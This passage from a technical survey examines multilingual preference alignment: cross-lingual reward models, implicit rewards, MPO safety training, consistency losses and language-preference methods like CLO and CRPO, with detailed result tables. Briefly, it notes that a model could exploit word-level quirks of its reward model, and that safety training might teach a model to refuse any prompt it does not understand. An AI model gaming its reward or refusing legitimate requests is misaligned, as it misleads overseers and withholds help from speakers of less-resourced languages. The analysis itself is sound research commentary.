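This may work because judging takes less knowledge of a language than writing does. A model needs Turkish grammar and idiom to write a good Turkish summary, but to judge one it only has to understand Turkish well enough to detect flaws such as a missing main point. The qualities of a good summary are much the same in Turkish and English, so a model that already reads both languages may need to learn them only once. This reasoning holds only if a good English answer would still be good in translation, which is less likely when the right answer depends on the culture.

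### Reward models trained in a different language

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on summarisation and dialogue. For summarisation, they had human ratings in six languages and trained a separate reward model on each language's ratings, starting from a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. They then used every reward model to guide summaries in every language, by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes 64 answers, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

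People then compared the guided summaries with summaries from the same model after SFT alone, but only in English and Spanish. The table shows how often they preferred the guided summary.

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
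| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |

A foreign-language reward model beat the same-language one in 11 of 20 cases. Each figure comes from only 100 or 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. The human results therefore show that foreign reward models work about as well as same-language ones, but not that they work better.

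An evaluation using Google's PaLM 2 covered many more summaries. In it, the English reward model beat the target language's own reward model in all five other languages under best-of-n, for example by 70.7% to 63.6% in Russian. This may be partly because English had more training data, about 14,000 ratings compared with about 8,000 for each other language. Data quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish reward model also had only about 8,000 ratings and still narrowly beat the German, Spanish, Russian and Vietnamese reward models in their own languages.

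Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of its training language, such as giving higher scores to certain words. A model writing in that language can learn to exploit these quirks, whereas one writing in another language rarely produces those words. To check this, they tried to predict the reward scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model scored text in its training language and 63% when it scored text in another. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to explain much.

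The dialogue results are less encouraging. The best human win rate, 71.4%, came from a Spanish reward model guiding English dialogue. Developers would mostly want to use an English reward model to guide Spanish dialogue, but people preferred the new answers in that setup only 52.0% of the time. The win rate was 65.0% when PaLM 2 judged the same comparison, so the automated evaluation may have overestimated the improvement.

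Using an English reward model also doesn't remove the need for examples in the target language. When SFT used real Turkish summaries, alignment with the English reward model gave a win rate of 67.2% in Turkish. The win rate fell to 47.1% when SFT used English summaries translated into Turkish. Turkish summaries translated into English and back gave 61.7%, so most of the loss came from the English summaries being a different kind of text, and less from translation errors.

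### English preferences against their translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, used preference data with the same content in every language. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs on helpfulness and safety, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each version. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, with 50% expected by chance.

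| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, English pairs | Qwen2.5 3B, translated pairs | Qwen2.5 3B, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

The English pairs gave higher overall scores in every comparison, but in Korean and Chinese this was largely due to the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and programming. On Chinese reasoning, the Llama reward model scored 79.3% after training on English and 52.6% after training on Chinese. On Chinese chat, the translated pairs did better, scoring 68.7% against 54.7% for the English pairs. Without the reasoning category, the translated pairs lead by 2 to 3 points in Chinese, and the English lead in Korean shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.5.

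A score as low as 52.6% suggests that the translated reasoning examples were flawed. Translation can break code, which is why Paul and colleagues left it untranslated. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that English training changed the base model's internal representations the least and Korean training the most. Both explanations may be true. The comparison is between English preferences and machine translations of them, so it doesn't show how English would compare with preferences collected from Korean speakers.

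The team also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the team applied DPO to those pairs. Training with the English reward model raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. The reward models trained on translations did no better than the English one in any of the four languages, and tied with it in Chinese.

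### Implicit cross-lingual rewarding

A model that has had DPO training in English can itself serve as the judge, through its implicit reward. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, built a training loop on this:

1. Take a model trained with DPO on English preferences, and keep a copy from before that training as the reference. The team used a version of Llama 3 8B.
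2. Translate 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and have the model write ten answers to each prompt in each language.
3. Score every answer against the English version of its prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the target language.
4. Pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, attach the prompt in the target language, and train on the pairs with DPO. An extra term in the loss makes the better answer more likely.
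5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

The score of an answer y is

R(y) = β log(π(y | English prompt) / π_ref(y | English prompt)) − α × length(y)

where π is the DPO-trained model, π_ref is the reference, and α sets a penalty for length. Suppose β is 0.1, and English DPO training raised the log-probability of one German answer from −200 to −180 and lowered that of another from −195 to −205. Before the length penalty, their scores are 2.0 and −1.0, so the first becomes the better answer in the pair, although the second was likelier to begin with. What counts is how far the English training moved each answer.

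The English prompt matters because the original DPO training only compared answers to English prompts. Scoring answers against the translated prompt also helped in most languages, but less. Translating the answers into English before scoring them made the results worse in every language except English.

The team measured progress on X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual set of open-ended prompts, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo. These are length-controlled win rates:

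| Stage | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.2% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| After round 1 | 20.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| After round 2 | 21.2% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 18.2% |

The first round added 4.3 points on average and the second added 1.7. German gained another 3.4 points in the second round, while French hardly changed. The gap between English and the average of the other four languages narrowed from 6.2 points to 3.7, and the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.2, so the languages became more equal by both measures.

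Without the correction for length, the average rises from 13.7% to 26.4%, a gain of 12.7 points instead of 6.0. The corrected figures are more reliable because answers became a third longer over the two rounds despite the penalty.

The judge was fairly inaccurate. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o check 100 pairs per language, and it agreed with the judge's choice of the better answer in 71% of pairs in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. At 61%, the 39 wrong pairs in every 100 roughly cancel 39 of the right ones, leaving a net 22 correct pairs. The method evidently works despite this much noise, but a more accurate judge could produce larger gains from the same answers.

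### Better English references and an internal reward

A related family of methods ranks a model's answers in other languages by how well they agree with its own English answer. This goes wrong when the English answer is bad. In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) try to fix this by generating 30 English answers and choosing the one most consistent with the rest. For mathematics, they take a majority vote on the final number. For programming and open-ended prompts, they choose the answer most similar to the others. The target-language answer closest to the chosen English one becomes the better answer in a training pair, and the most distant becomes the worse one.

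To see how much the choice of reference matters, they also picked English references at random. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over all test languages.

| Task | Before training | Random English reference | Selected English reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 58.8% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, tests passed | 29.4% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended prompts, win rate | 33.6% | 39.1% | 42.8% |

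Selecting the reference accounts for about half of the total gain in mathematics and a fifth in programming, so poor references are a problem in both. Better references would add little more in mathematics, since references known to be correct gave 65.8%. Selecting a reference is harder for open-ended prompts, because the most typical answer isn't necessarily the best.

In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) wanted to avoid relying on translation systems, outside models or an English-trained judge. Answers to the same question have similar vectors in a model's middle layers whatever their language, so they rewarded each answer for its average similarity, in those layers, to the model's English answers to the same question.

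This reward failed when used on its own, because the easiest way to resemble an English answer is to write in English. The share of Spanish prompts answered in Spanish fell from 75% before training to 0.6% after two rounds, and the Spanish win rate on X-AlpacaEval fell from 11.3% to 1.5%.

The full method adds a check on the language, using the final layer, where the languages separate. If s is the similarity to the English answers, and d is how much closer the answer lies to typical text in the target language than to typical English text, the reward becomes

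R = s × σ(0.5 × (d − s))

so drifting towards English lowers it. With this check, the average length-controlled win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.8% after one round and 19.1% after two, a total gain of 6.8 points. About 90% of answers to Spanish prompts were now in Spanish. If English answers to Spanish prompts always lose, replying in the right language more often would by itself have raised the Spanish win rate from 11.3% to about 13.5%. The actual figure was 18.6%, so most of the improvement seems to come from better answers.

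Tran and colleagues used the same starting model and prompts as Yang and colleagues, whose average was 18.2%. The difference between the two methods' averages comes entirely from English. Over the other four languages, both average 17.5% after two rounds, though *LaCoMSA* improved faster, reaching 17.1% after one round compared with 15.5% for Yang and colleagues' method. An internal reward can therefore match an English-trained judge in Spanish, Russian, German and French. All four languages have plenty of digital text, although Tran and colleagues call them "lower-resource". *LaCoMSA* may work less well in a language such as Swahili, because the model's representations of Swahili are probably less similar to those of English.

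### Whether the answers must be the model's own

In *CroCo*, Zhang and colleagues used a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters and chose the pairs differently. The model being trained wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the better one in the pair, and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score became the worse one. Choosing the worse answer this way had worked well in earlier experiments in English.

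The trained version of EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters, beat the original on open-ended prompts in all seven main languages with both judge models. Its win rates were 53.8% to 58.4% with a Qwen judge and 51.1% to 56.9% with a Mistral judge. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the win rates were 55.5% to 66.3% with the Qwen judge, but only 47.4% to 54.9% with the Mistral judge. The reward model is also built on a Qwen model, so if the two have similar biases, the Qwen judge would overrate the kinds of responses that training rewarded.

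The team concludes that the gains require on-policy data, since a model learns most from comparing two answers when it could have written both. To test this, they trained EuroLLM on answers written by the smaller model. Its average score on a set of structured language tests across seven languages rose by 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 when it trained on its own answers. This is weak support for the claim, because the difference is small and the smaller model is also weaker, so its answers differed in quality as well as origin. Dang and colleagues got clear improvements from DPO on answers by other, stronger models, so on-policy data can't be strictly necessary.

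It is also unclear whether translating the prompts helped. Preference training in English alone raised EuroLLM's scores in six other languages by 0.4 points on average, and training in each language on translated prompts raised them by 0.9. Without Italian, which had only three test sets, English-only training raised scores slightly more, by 0.6 points compared with 0.3.

### How accurate judges are in each language

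These methods depend on how well the judge ranks answers within each language. Zhang and colleagues point out that their reward model's average scores differ little between languages, but this doesn't measure how well it ranks answers, since random scores would also have similar averages.

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy directly in *M-RewardBench*. They machine-translated RewardBench into 23 languages, removed untranslatable or badly translated items with the help of human reviewers, and tested 25 judges.

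| Judge | How it judges | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | asked which answer is better | 83.5% | 85.2% (French) | 81.9% (Persian) |
| Gemma 2 9B | asked which answer is better | 76.6% | 77.8% (Dutch, Portuguese) | 74.3% (Korean) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | trained reward model | 76.2% | 79.8% (Spanish) | 64.0% (Hebrew) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | implicit reward | 68.1% | 73.6% (German) | 57.5% (Persian) |

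Judges at that time were more accurate in some languages than in others, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of judge. Gemma and the Llama reward model have nearly the same average accuracy, but the reward model's varies by almost 16 points between languages and Gemma's by less than 4. Chat models that simply answered the question lost about 3 points on average compared with English, while trained reward models and implicit rewards lost more than 8. The Tülu result is the most relevant to implicit cross-lingual rewarding, which relies on the same kind of judge. At 57.5% accuracy in Persian, correctly judged pairs would outnumber wrongly judged ones by only about 15 in every 100.

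Newer judges tend to perform better and more evenly across languages. The reward model in *CroCo* averages 88.2% across the 23 languages and 90.7% in the six western European languages that the paper lists separately, which implies about 87.3% in the other 17. For the newer Qwen judge, the corresponding figures for the two groups are 91.3% and 90.6%, so the gap is very small. But the Mistral judge, released in 2025, averages 78.9%, below GPT-4 Turbo.

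Some of the measured loss outside English comes from the test itself. Gureja and colleagues found that judges scored 1 to 3 points higher when a better translation system had translated the items. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on their Chinese version of RewardBench but 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' version. Gureja and colleagues' benchmark also leaves out Bengali, Swahili, Irish and Welsh, although these training methods have been tried on all four.

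An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee good training results either. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, same-language reward models were most accurate for Turkish and Spanish summaries, but training with the English reward model produced better summaries in both languages, as judged by PaLM 2.

On safety items, the ten best judges in *M-RewardBench* were on average 6 points less accurate in other languages than in English. In all eight comparisons, Hong and colleagues' English-trained reward models scored 0.2 to 4.5 points higher on such items than the ones trained on translations. None of these teams measured how often the models they trained gave unsafe responses. An English judge can recognise a good refusal in Korean fairly reliably, but these experiments don't show that training with it makes a model refuse in Korean.

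### Gains in low-resource languages

Yang and colleagues repeated their two rounds with Thai, Bengali and Swahili. The win rates below are not corrected for length, so they probably overstate the gains.

| Stage | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.4% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| After round 1 | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| After round 2 | 32.1% | 29.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |

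Thai gained about as much as English, Bengali gained 9.7 points, and Swahili gained only 2.9. The gap to English grew from 13 points to 18 in Bengali and from 14 to 26 in Swahili. As a share of the English win rate, Bengali's rose from a quarter to more than two fifths, but Swahili's stayed at a fifth. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method provides a strong signal for any language, but the Swahili result does not support this.

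The poor result in Swahili has two likely causes. The judge may rank Swahili answers badly, and the model may not write any good answers for it to choose. The paper reports the judge's accuracy only for the five languages of the main experiment, so its results can't separate the two causes.

*CM-Align* provides some evidence for the second reason, because its training included no Swahili and therefore no judging of Swahili answers. The team trained models on English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian, then tested them on mathematics in other languages. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 51.2% to 61.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 3.2% to 8.0% for Qwen2.5 3B, although Qwen solved about 81% of the same problems in English. Since the method was the same, the difference must lie in the models, most likely in how much Swahili each had learned beforehand.

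Win rates can also overstate a model's ability in a low-resource language. After *CM-Align* training, Llama 3 8B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 81.5% of open-ended prompts in Bengali but only 64.8% in English. This is most likely because GPT-3.5 Turbo was weak in Bengali.

The results for smaller European languages are more favourable. In *CroCo*, preference training improved EuroLLM's answers in Galician, Welsh, Maltese and Irish, with the largest gains in Galician and Welsh. However, EuroLLM only partly caught up with a larger Google model, and only in Galician and Maltese.

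## Training experiments that tie each translated pair to its English original

A developer who machine-translates a preference pair still has the English original, which ordinary DPO doesn't use. Since 2025, several teams have built that original into the training objective. MPO takes the simplest approach, using the model's preference between the two English answers as a target for its preference in the other language.

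### How MPO sets its target

Zhao and colleagues began with a measurement. They took 100 harmful English prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translated them into five languages. For each pair they calculated a reward gap:

gap = log π(safe answer | prompt) / length of safe answer − log π(unsafe answer | prompt) / length of unsafe answer

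Unlike the reward gap in DPO, this gap uses no reference model and is averaged over the tokens of each answer. The averaging matters because refusals tend to be short and unsafe answers long, and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili, the gap averaged 0.05, a factor of 1.05.

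The team also had three models answer the same prompts and counted the unsafe replies.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe | Gemma-2 9B, gap | Gemma-2 9B, unsafe | Qwen2.5 7B, gap | Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
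| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

Languages with a larger reward gap nearly always had fewer unsafe replies. But there are only six languages, and their order roughly follows how much text each has online, so the gap may mostly reflect how well a model handles the language. English also had an advantage because its safe answers were apparently refusals generated by the model itself, to which it would naturally assign a high probability, while the safe answers in other languages were Google's translations. The pattern also depends on the formula. With DPO's version of the reward gap, Llama 3.1 had a larger gap in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), although it was far less safe in Bengali.

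MPO trains the model to reproduce the English gap in the other languages. Its loss for each pair has two parts:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − English gap)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

With β at 1 and Llama's average gaps, the first part of the loss is (0.05 − 1.58)², or about 2.34. Training lowers it by making the safe Swahili answer more likely or the unsafe one less likely. It falls to 0.34 when the Swahili gap is 1.00 and to zero when the gap is 1.58. Beyond that it rises again, so training pulls the gap back down. The paper's appendix states that the model would then keep or even enlarge the gap, but the gradient has the opposite sign. DPO has no such stopping point, since a larger lead always lowers its loss. For Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 the team set β to 1.5, so the first part reaches zero when the other language's gap is two thirds of the English gap.

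The second part keeps the model's English from drifting. Here h is the vector that represents the English prompt at its last token, and h_ref is the same vector in a frozen copy of the model. The frozen copy also supplies the English gap, for a good reason. When the team calculated the English gap on the model being trained, Llama's unsafe-response rate in English rose from 14.6% to 56.5%. Two gaps can also become equal if the larger one shrinks, and a moving target allows that. (Gemma-2 hardly suffered from the same change.)

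### What MPO did to the gap between languages

For training, Zhao and colleagues translated 100 pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which made 700 pairs with the English originals. They compared MPO with SFT and eight preference methods trained on the same data. The strongest competitor was ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model. These are the unsafe-response rates for Llama 3.1 on MultiJail:

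| Language | Before training | DPO | ORPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 21.3% | 10.8% |
| Swahili minus English, points | 23.2 | 30.8 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Swahili divided by English | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |

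DPO more than halved the English rate and left Swahili almost unchanged, so the language gap widened from 23.2 points to 30.8. In Bengali, by contrast, DPO narrowed the gap. MPO cut the Swahili gap to 8.6 points, but the ratio grew from 2.6 to 4.9, because English lost 85% of its unsafe answers and Swahili 71%. ORPO left the two languages closer by ratio, with twice as many unsafe answers in Swahili as MPO. A Swahili speaker is clearly better off with MPO. (The paper gives MPO's average over the six languages as 5.98%, but the individual rates average 5.50%.)

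Gains were smaller on the other two models. Gemma-2's rate of unsafe replies in Swahili fell from 14.6% to 7.9%. Qwen2.5's fell only from 98.1% to 92.4%, but most of those replies were probably confused rather than harmful, since the team counts irrelevant replies as unsafe. Qwen2.5 writes Swahili too poorly to produce a meaningful refusal, whatever its training target. GPT-4o gave its Swahili 2.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation.

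General ability changed little on any of the three. Llama's English score on a broad knowledge test went from 67.7% to 67.1%, and its average in the other languages went from 45.4% to 44.7%. These tests rule out a model that refuses everything, but the team did not measure over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect when the better answer in every training pair is a refusal.

### How much the English original contributes

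The team tested whether the English gap is a good target by replacing it with other targets. The table shows unsafe-response rates for Llama 3.1, averaged over the six MultiJail languages, and the MT-Bench score where the paper reports one.

| Target for the reward gap | Unsafe-response rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 5.17 |
| English gap of the same pair | 5.5% | 5.25 |
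| Arabic gap of the same pair | 17.0% | |
| Swahili gap of the same pair | 44.5% | |
| Bengali gap of the same pair | 58.2% | |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 7.2% | 4.99 |
| Fixed at 1.58 | 5.1% | 5.17 |
| Fixed at 2.0 | 2.1% | 4.47 |

Bengali and Swahili made the model less safe than it was before training. The formula predicts this because a target close to zero trains the model to assign similar probabilities to safe and unsafe answers. Arabic, the second-safest language, nearly halved the average rate, though the rate in Swahili still rose to 46.4%.

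The results with fixed targets are more of a problem for Zhao and colleagues' rationale, which is that matching each pair to its own English original gives finer supervision than one number for the whole dataset. A fixed target of 1.58, the average English gap, did about as well, with slightly fewer unsafe answers and a difference of 0.08 on MT-Bench. So the English originals may contribute little beyond showing how large a gap to aim for. Any developer could find a suitable number by trial and error, although a target of 2.0 already damaged general ability.

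However, Chinese worked better than English as the target for Qwen2.5, which is strong in both languages. The average unsafe-response rate fell from 37.6% to 30.3% with Chinese as the target, but only to 35.6% with English. The average gaps in the two languages are nearly the same (1.81 and 1.87), so the average gap can't be the only thing that matters.

The term that holds English in place did more to preserve performance in other languages than in English. Removing it lowered the average unsafe-response rate slightly further, to 4.9%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.26 to 4.41 in Japanese and from 4.11 to 3.46 in Bengali, while the English score barely changed. Leaving out the averaging over length raised the unsafe-response rate to 45.1%, well above that of the untrained model.

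### Poor translations and more data

Zhao and colleagues designed MPO for noisy translations, so they repeated the training with data translated by NLLB models of three sizes (600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters). MPO was the safest method with all three, while the results of the other methods varied considerably. A harsher test used translations that the language model had produced itself. In that test, DPO with an added imitation term gave unsafe-response rates of 80.0% in Bengali and 81.3% in Swahili, while MPO gave 8.9% and 11.1%.

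The loss does not screen out bad translations. Suppose a garbled pair has a gap of −0.5 and a sound one a gap of 0.5. With a target of 1.58, the garbled pair is 2.08 away and the sound one 1.08, so the garbled pair gets almost twice the push. Experiments found that MPO tolerates noise, but the reason is therefore unclear. Stopping the push at a moderate gap may help. The imitation term may also have made DPO look unusually bad in the last test, because that term trains the model to reproduce the faulty translations.

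Adding more translated pairs per language brought diminishing returns for every method, and some competing methods got worse. This result is useful for languages where careful translation is expensive, but it comes only from Llama 3.1 8B, which had already had safety training and may only have needed to extend its existing refusals to other languages.

### Pulling translated prompts together

All these experiments require translated answers, which are the hardest part of a pair to translate well. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) translate only the prompts. They train on English preference pairs with ordinary DPO and add a multilingual consistency loss, which rewards the model for representing a prompt the same way in every language.

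The calculation has four steps:

1. Feed the model one prompt in m languages, and take the final layer's vector at the last token of each version.
2. Pass each vector through a small linear layer, which trains along with the model, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Put the m vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ. These measure how much of the matrix lies along each of m perpendicular directions, and their squares always add up to m.
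4. Compute the loss, in which the temperature τ sets how sharply the largest value has to dominate:

consistency loss = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

For two languages whose vectors have a cosine similarity c of zero or more, σ₁ = √(1 + c) and σ₂ = √(1 − c). If the English and Swahili versions are unrelated (c = 0), both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If c is 0.96, the values are 1.4 and 0.2, and with τ at 0.2 the loss is about 0.002. The same formula works for ten languages at once, with no need to compare each one to English separately.

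Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B on 2,835 prompts in ten languages. For comparison, they trained both models with MPO on translations of the same pairs. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 answered safely on 180 held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, in English and in the five languages the team classes as low-resource.

| Language | Before training | English-only DPO | MPO | English-only DPO with consistency loss |
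|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 77.2% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 70.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 59.4% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 42.8% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 92.8% |

With the consistency loss, the gap between English and Pashto shrank from 72.2 points to 8.3. The ratio of unsafe answers in Pashto to those in English rose from 12 to 16, but the later figure is based on only one unsafe answer in English and 16 in Pashto. On MultiJail prompts in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese, which were not in the training set, Qwen's average unsafe-response rate fell from 8.1% to 0.5% with the consistency loss and to 3.6% with English-only DPO.

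MPO did much worse here than in its own paper. On Gemma-2 it lowered the average share of safe answers from 81.8% to 79.0%. Bu and colleagues attribute such differences to data quality, which is plausible because Zhao and colleagues used the model's own refusals as the better answers, whereas Bu and colleagues used answers written by another model. MPO may depend on that detail more than Zhao and colleagues realised. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports a more favourable result from directly editing a few weights in models trained with MPO. The combination left the fewest unsafe answers on nearly all the models tested, so the edit evidently prevents some unsafe answers that MPO alone does not.

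### Safe answers in the wrong language

After MPO, Qwen gave safe answers to only 4.4% of the Swahili PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, yet its unsafe-response rate on Swahili MultiJail prompts was just 0.3%. These figures can both be right if most of the replies were harmless but useless. The PKU-SafeRLHF judge scored answers on following the user's instructions as well as on harmlessness. The MultiJail judge had a separate category for nonsense and irrelevant replies, which Bu and colleagues apparently do not count as unsafe. How such replies are counted can change the rate substantially. For the untrained Qwen model, the unsafe-response rate on Swahili MultiJail prompts is 30.8% in their paper and 98.1% in that of Zhao and colleagues.

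The 92.8% for the consistency loss calls for similar caution. Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often answers in English when prompted in low-resource languages. In one example, it responds to a Swahili prompt by asking, in English, for the question in another language. The design makes this likely, because the model computes the first word of its answer from the final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, and the consistency loss pulls that vector towards its English counterpart. Tran and colleagues saw the same drift when they rewarded answers for resembling English ones, and needed a separate check on the language to stop it. Bu and colleagues do not report how often the replies were in the user's language, so we don't know what share of Swahili speakers would get a refusal they can read.

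The team also noticed that the trained model blocks harmful prompts when it is unsure what they mean. A test of translation quality is consistent with this observation. After using GPT-4o to translate the original prompts, the team tried translations from NLLB, as well as GPT-4o translations in which they had damaged 30% of the sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text.

| Source of the translated prompts | Safe answers, ten languages | General knowledge, many languages |
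|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 52.7% |
| NLLB | 96.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o, 30% damaged | 96.6% | 45.8% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that safety is a high-level property that moderate noise hardly affects. But if training on damaged prompts teaches the model to refuse as well as training on intact ones does, the model may have learned to refuse whatever it doesn't understand. The consistency loss doesn't prevent this, because it pulls translations of the same prompt together without keeping different prompts apart. Testing the model on harmless questions in Swahili or Kurdish would show whether this happened, but the paper reports no such test.

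Some of the damage to general knowledge can be avoided. Applying the loss to a middle layer preserved more knowledge but improved safety less. A stricter version of the loss, which directly maximised the similarity of every pair of languages, produced safe answers 98.1% of the time but cut the knowledge score to 45.9%. Gemma-2's knowledge score instead rose from 49.3% to 54.6%.

### Using the English answer as a rival

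Developers can train a model not to fall back on English. In *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs from an English answer and its translation into a language such as Swahili. They give the model the same prompt in both languages, and the better answer is always the one in the prompt's language. Their method, cross-lingual optimization (CLO), applies the DPO loss to both pairs and adds ordinary SFT on the Swahili answers only. Because the two answers have the same content, the comparison teaches the model which language to use, not what makes an answer good.

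The team translated 6,400 English examples into each of six languages, trained a separate model for each, and had GPT-4o compare the results with those of SFT alone. With Llama 3 8B, CLO won 83.0% of comparisons in Swahili, 77.8% in Korean and 54.6% in German. With Llama 2 7B, CLO did about as well on 1,600 Swahili examples as SFT did on 6,400.

Much of the Swahili gain probably comes from the model answering in Swahili at all, since the judge took the language of the reply into account. On a multiple-choice reading test, where the model writes nothing, the Llama 3 model scored 42.6% in Swahili after CLO and 42.0% after SFT. In Korean, however, the reading score rose from 46.7% to 57.7%.

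A later method from the same university, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), combines the lesson about language with one about quality. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, start from a full preference pair and its translation, so that each Swahili prompt has four possible answers. They rank them in this order:

1. the better answer in Swahili
2. the better answer in English
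3. the worse answer in Swahili
4. the worse answer in English

The key decision in the ranking is to put a good answer in the wrong language second and a bad answer in the right language third. The four answers form six pairs, and CRPO adds up the weighted DPO loss for all of them. The answers have fixed values of 9, 7, 5 and 4, from top to bottom. A pair's weight is the difference between its two values, multiplied by a factor that shrinks the further apart the model currently ranks the two answers. This factor is about 0.37 for neighbours and 0.13 for answers two places apart. A further term, with four times the weight of the ranking, trains the model to imitate the best answer.

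The team chose the values so that quality would count for more than language. The values of the two Swahili answers differ by 4, while those of the two better answers differ by only 2. However, the distance factor reverses this once the model ranks the answers correctly. The quality contrast then has a weight of 4 × 0.13, or about 0.52, and the language contrast has a weight of 2 × 0.37, or about 0.74.

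### Results by resource level

Lee, Kim and colleagues had a GPT-5 model translate 3,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, into five languages. They then trained three models on English plus one of these languages at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates against SFT alone, so a figure below 50% means preference training made the answers worse. In the table, "DPO" means SFT followed by DPO on the better and worse answers within each language.

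| Language | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, CLO | Llama 3 8B, CRPO | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, CLO | Llama 2 7B, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 58.7% | 62.5% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 64.2% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 52.4% | 68.0% | 57.9% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 53.9% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 38.6% | 44.5% | 44.1% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 35.7% | 53.9% | 34.9% | 33.2% | 37.5% |

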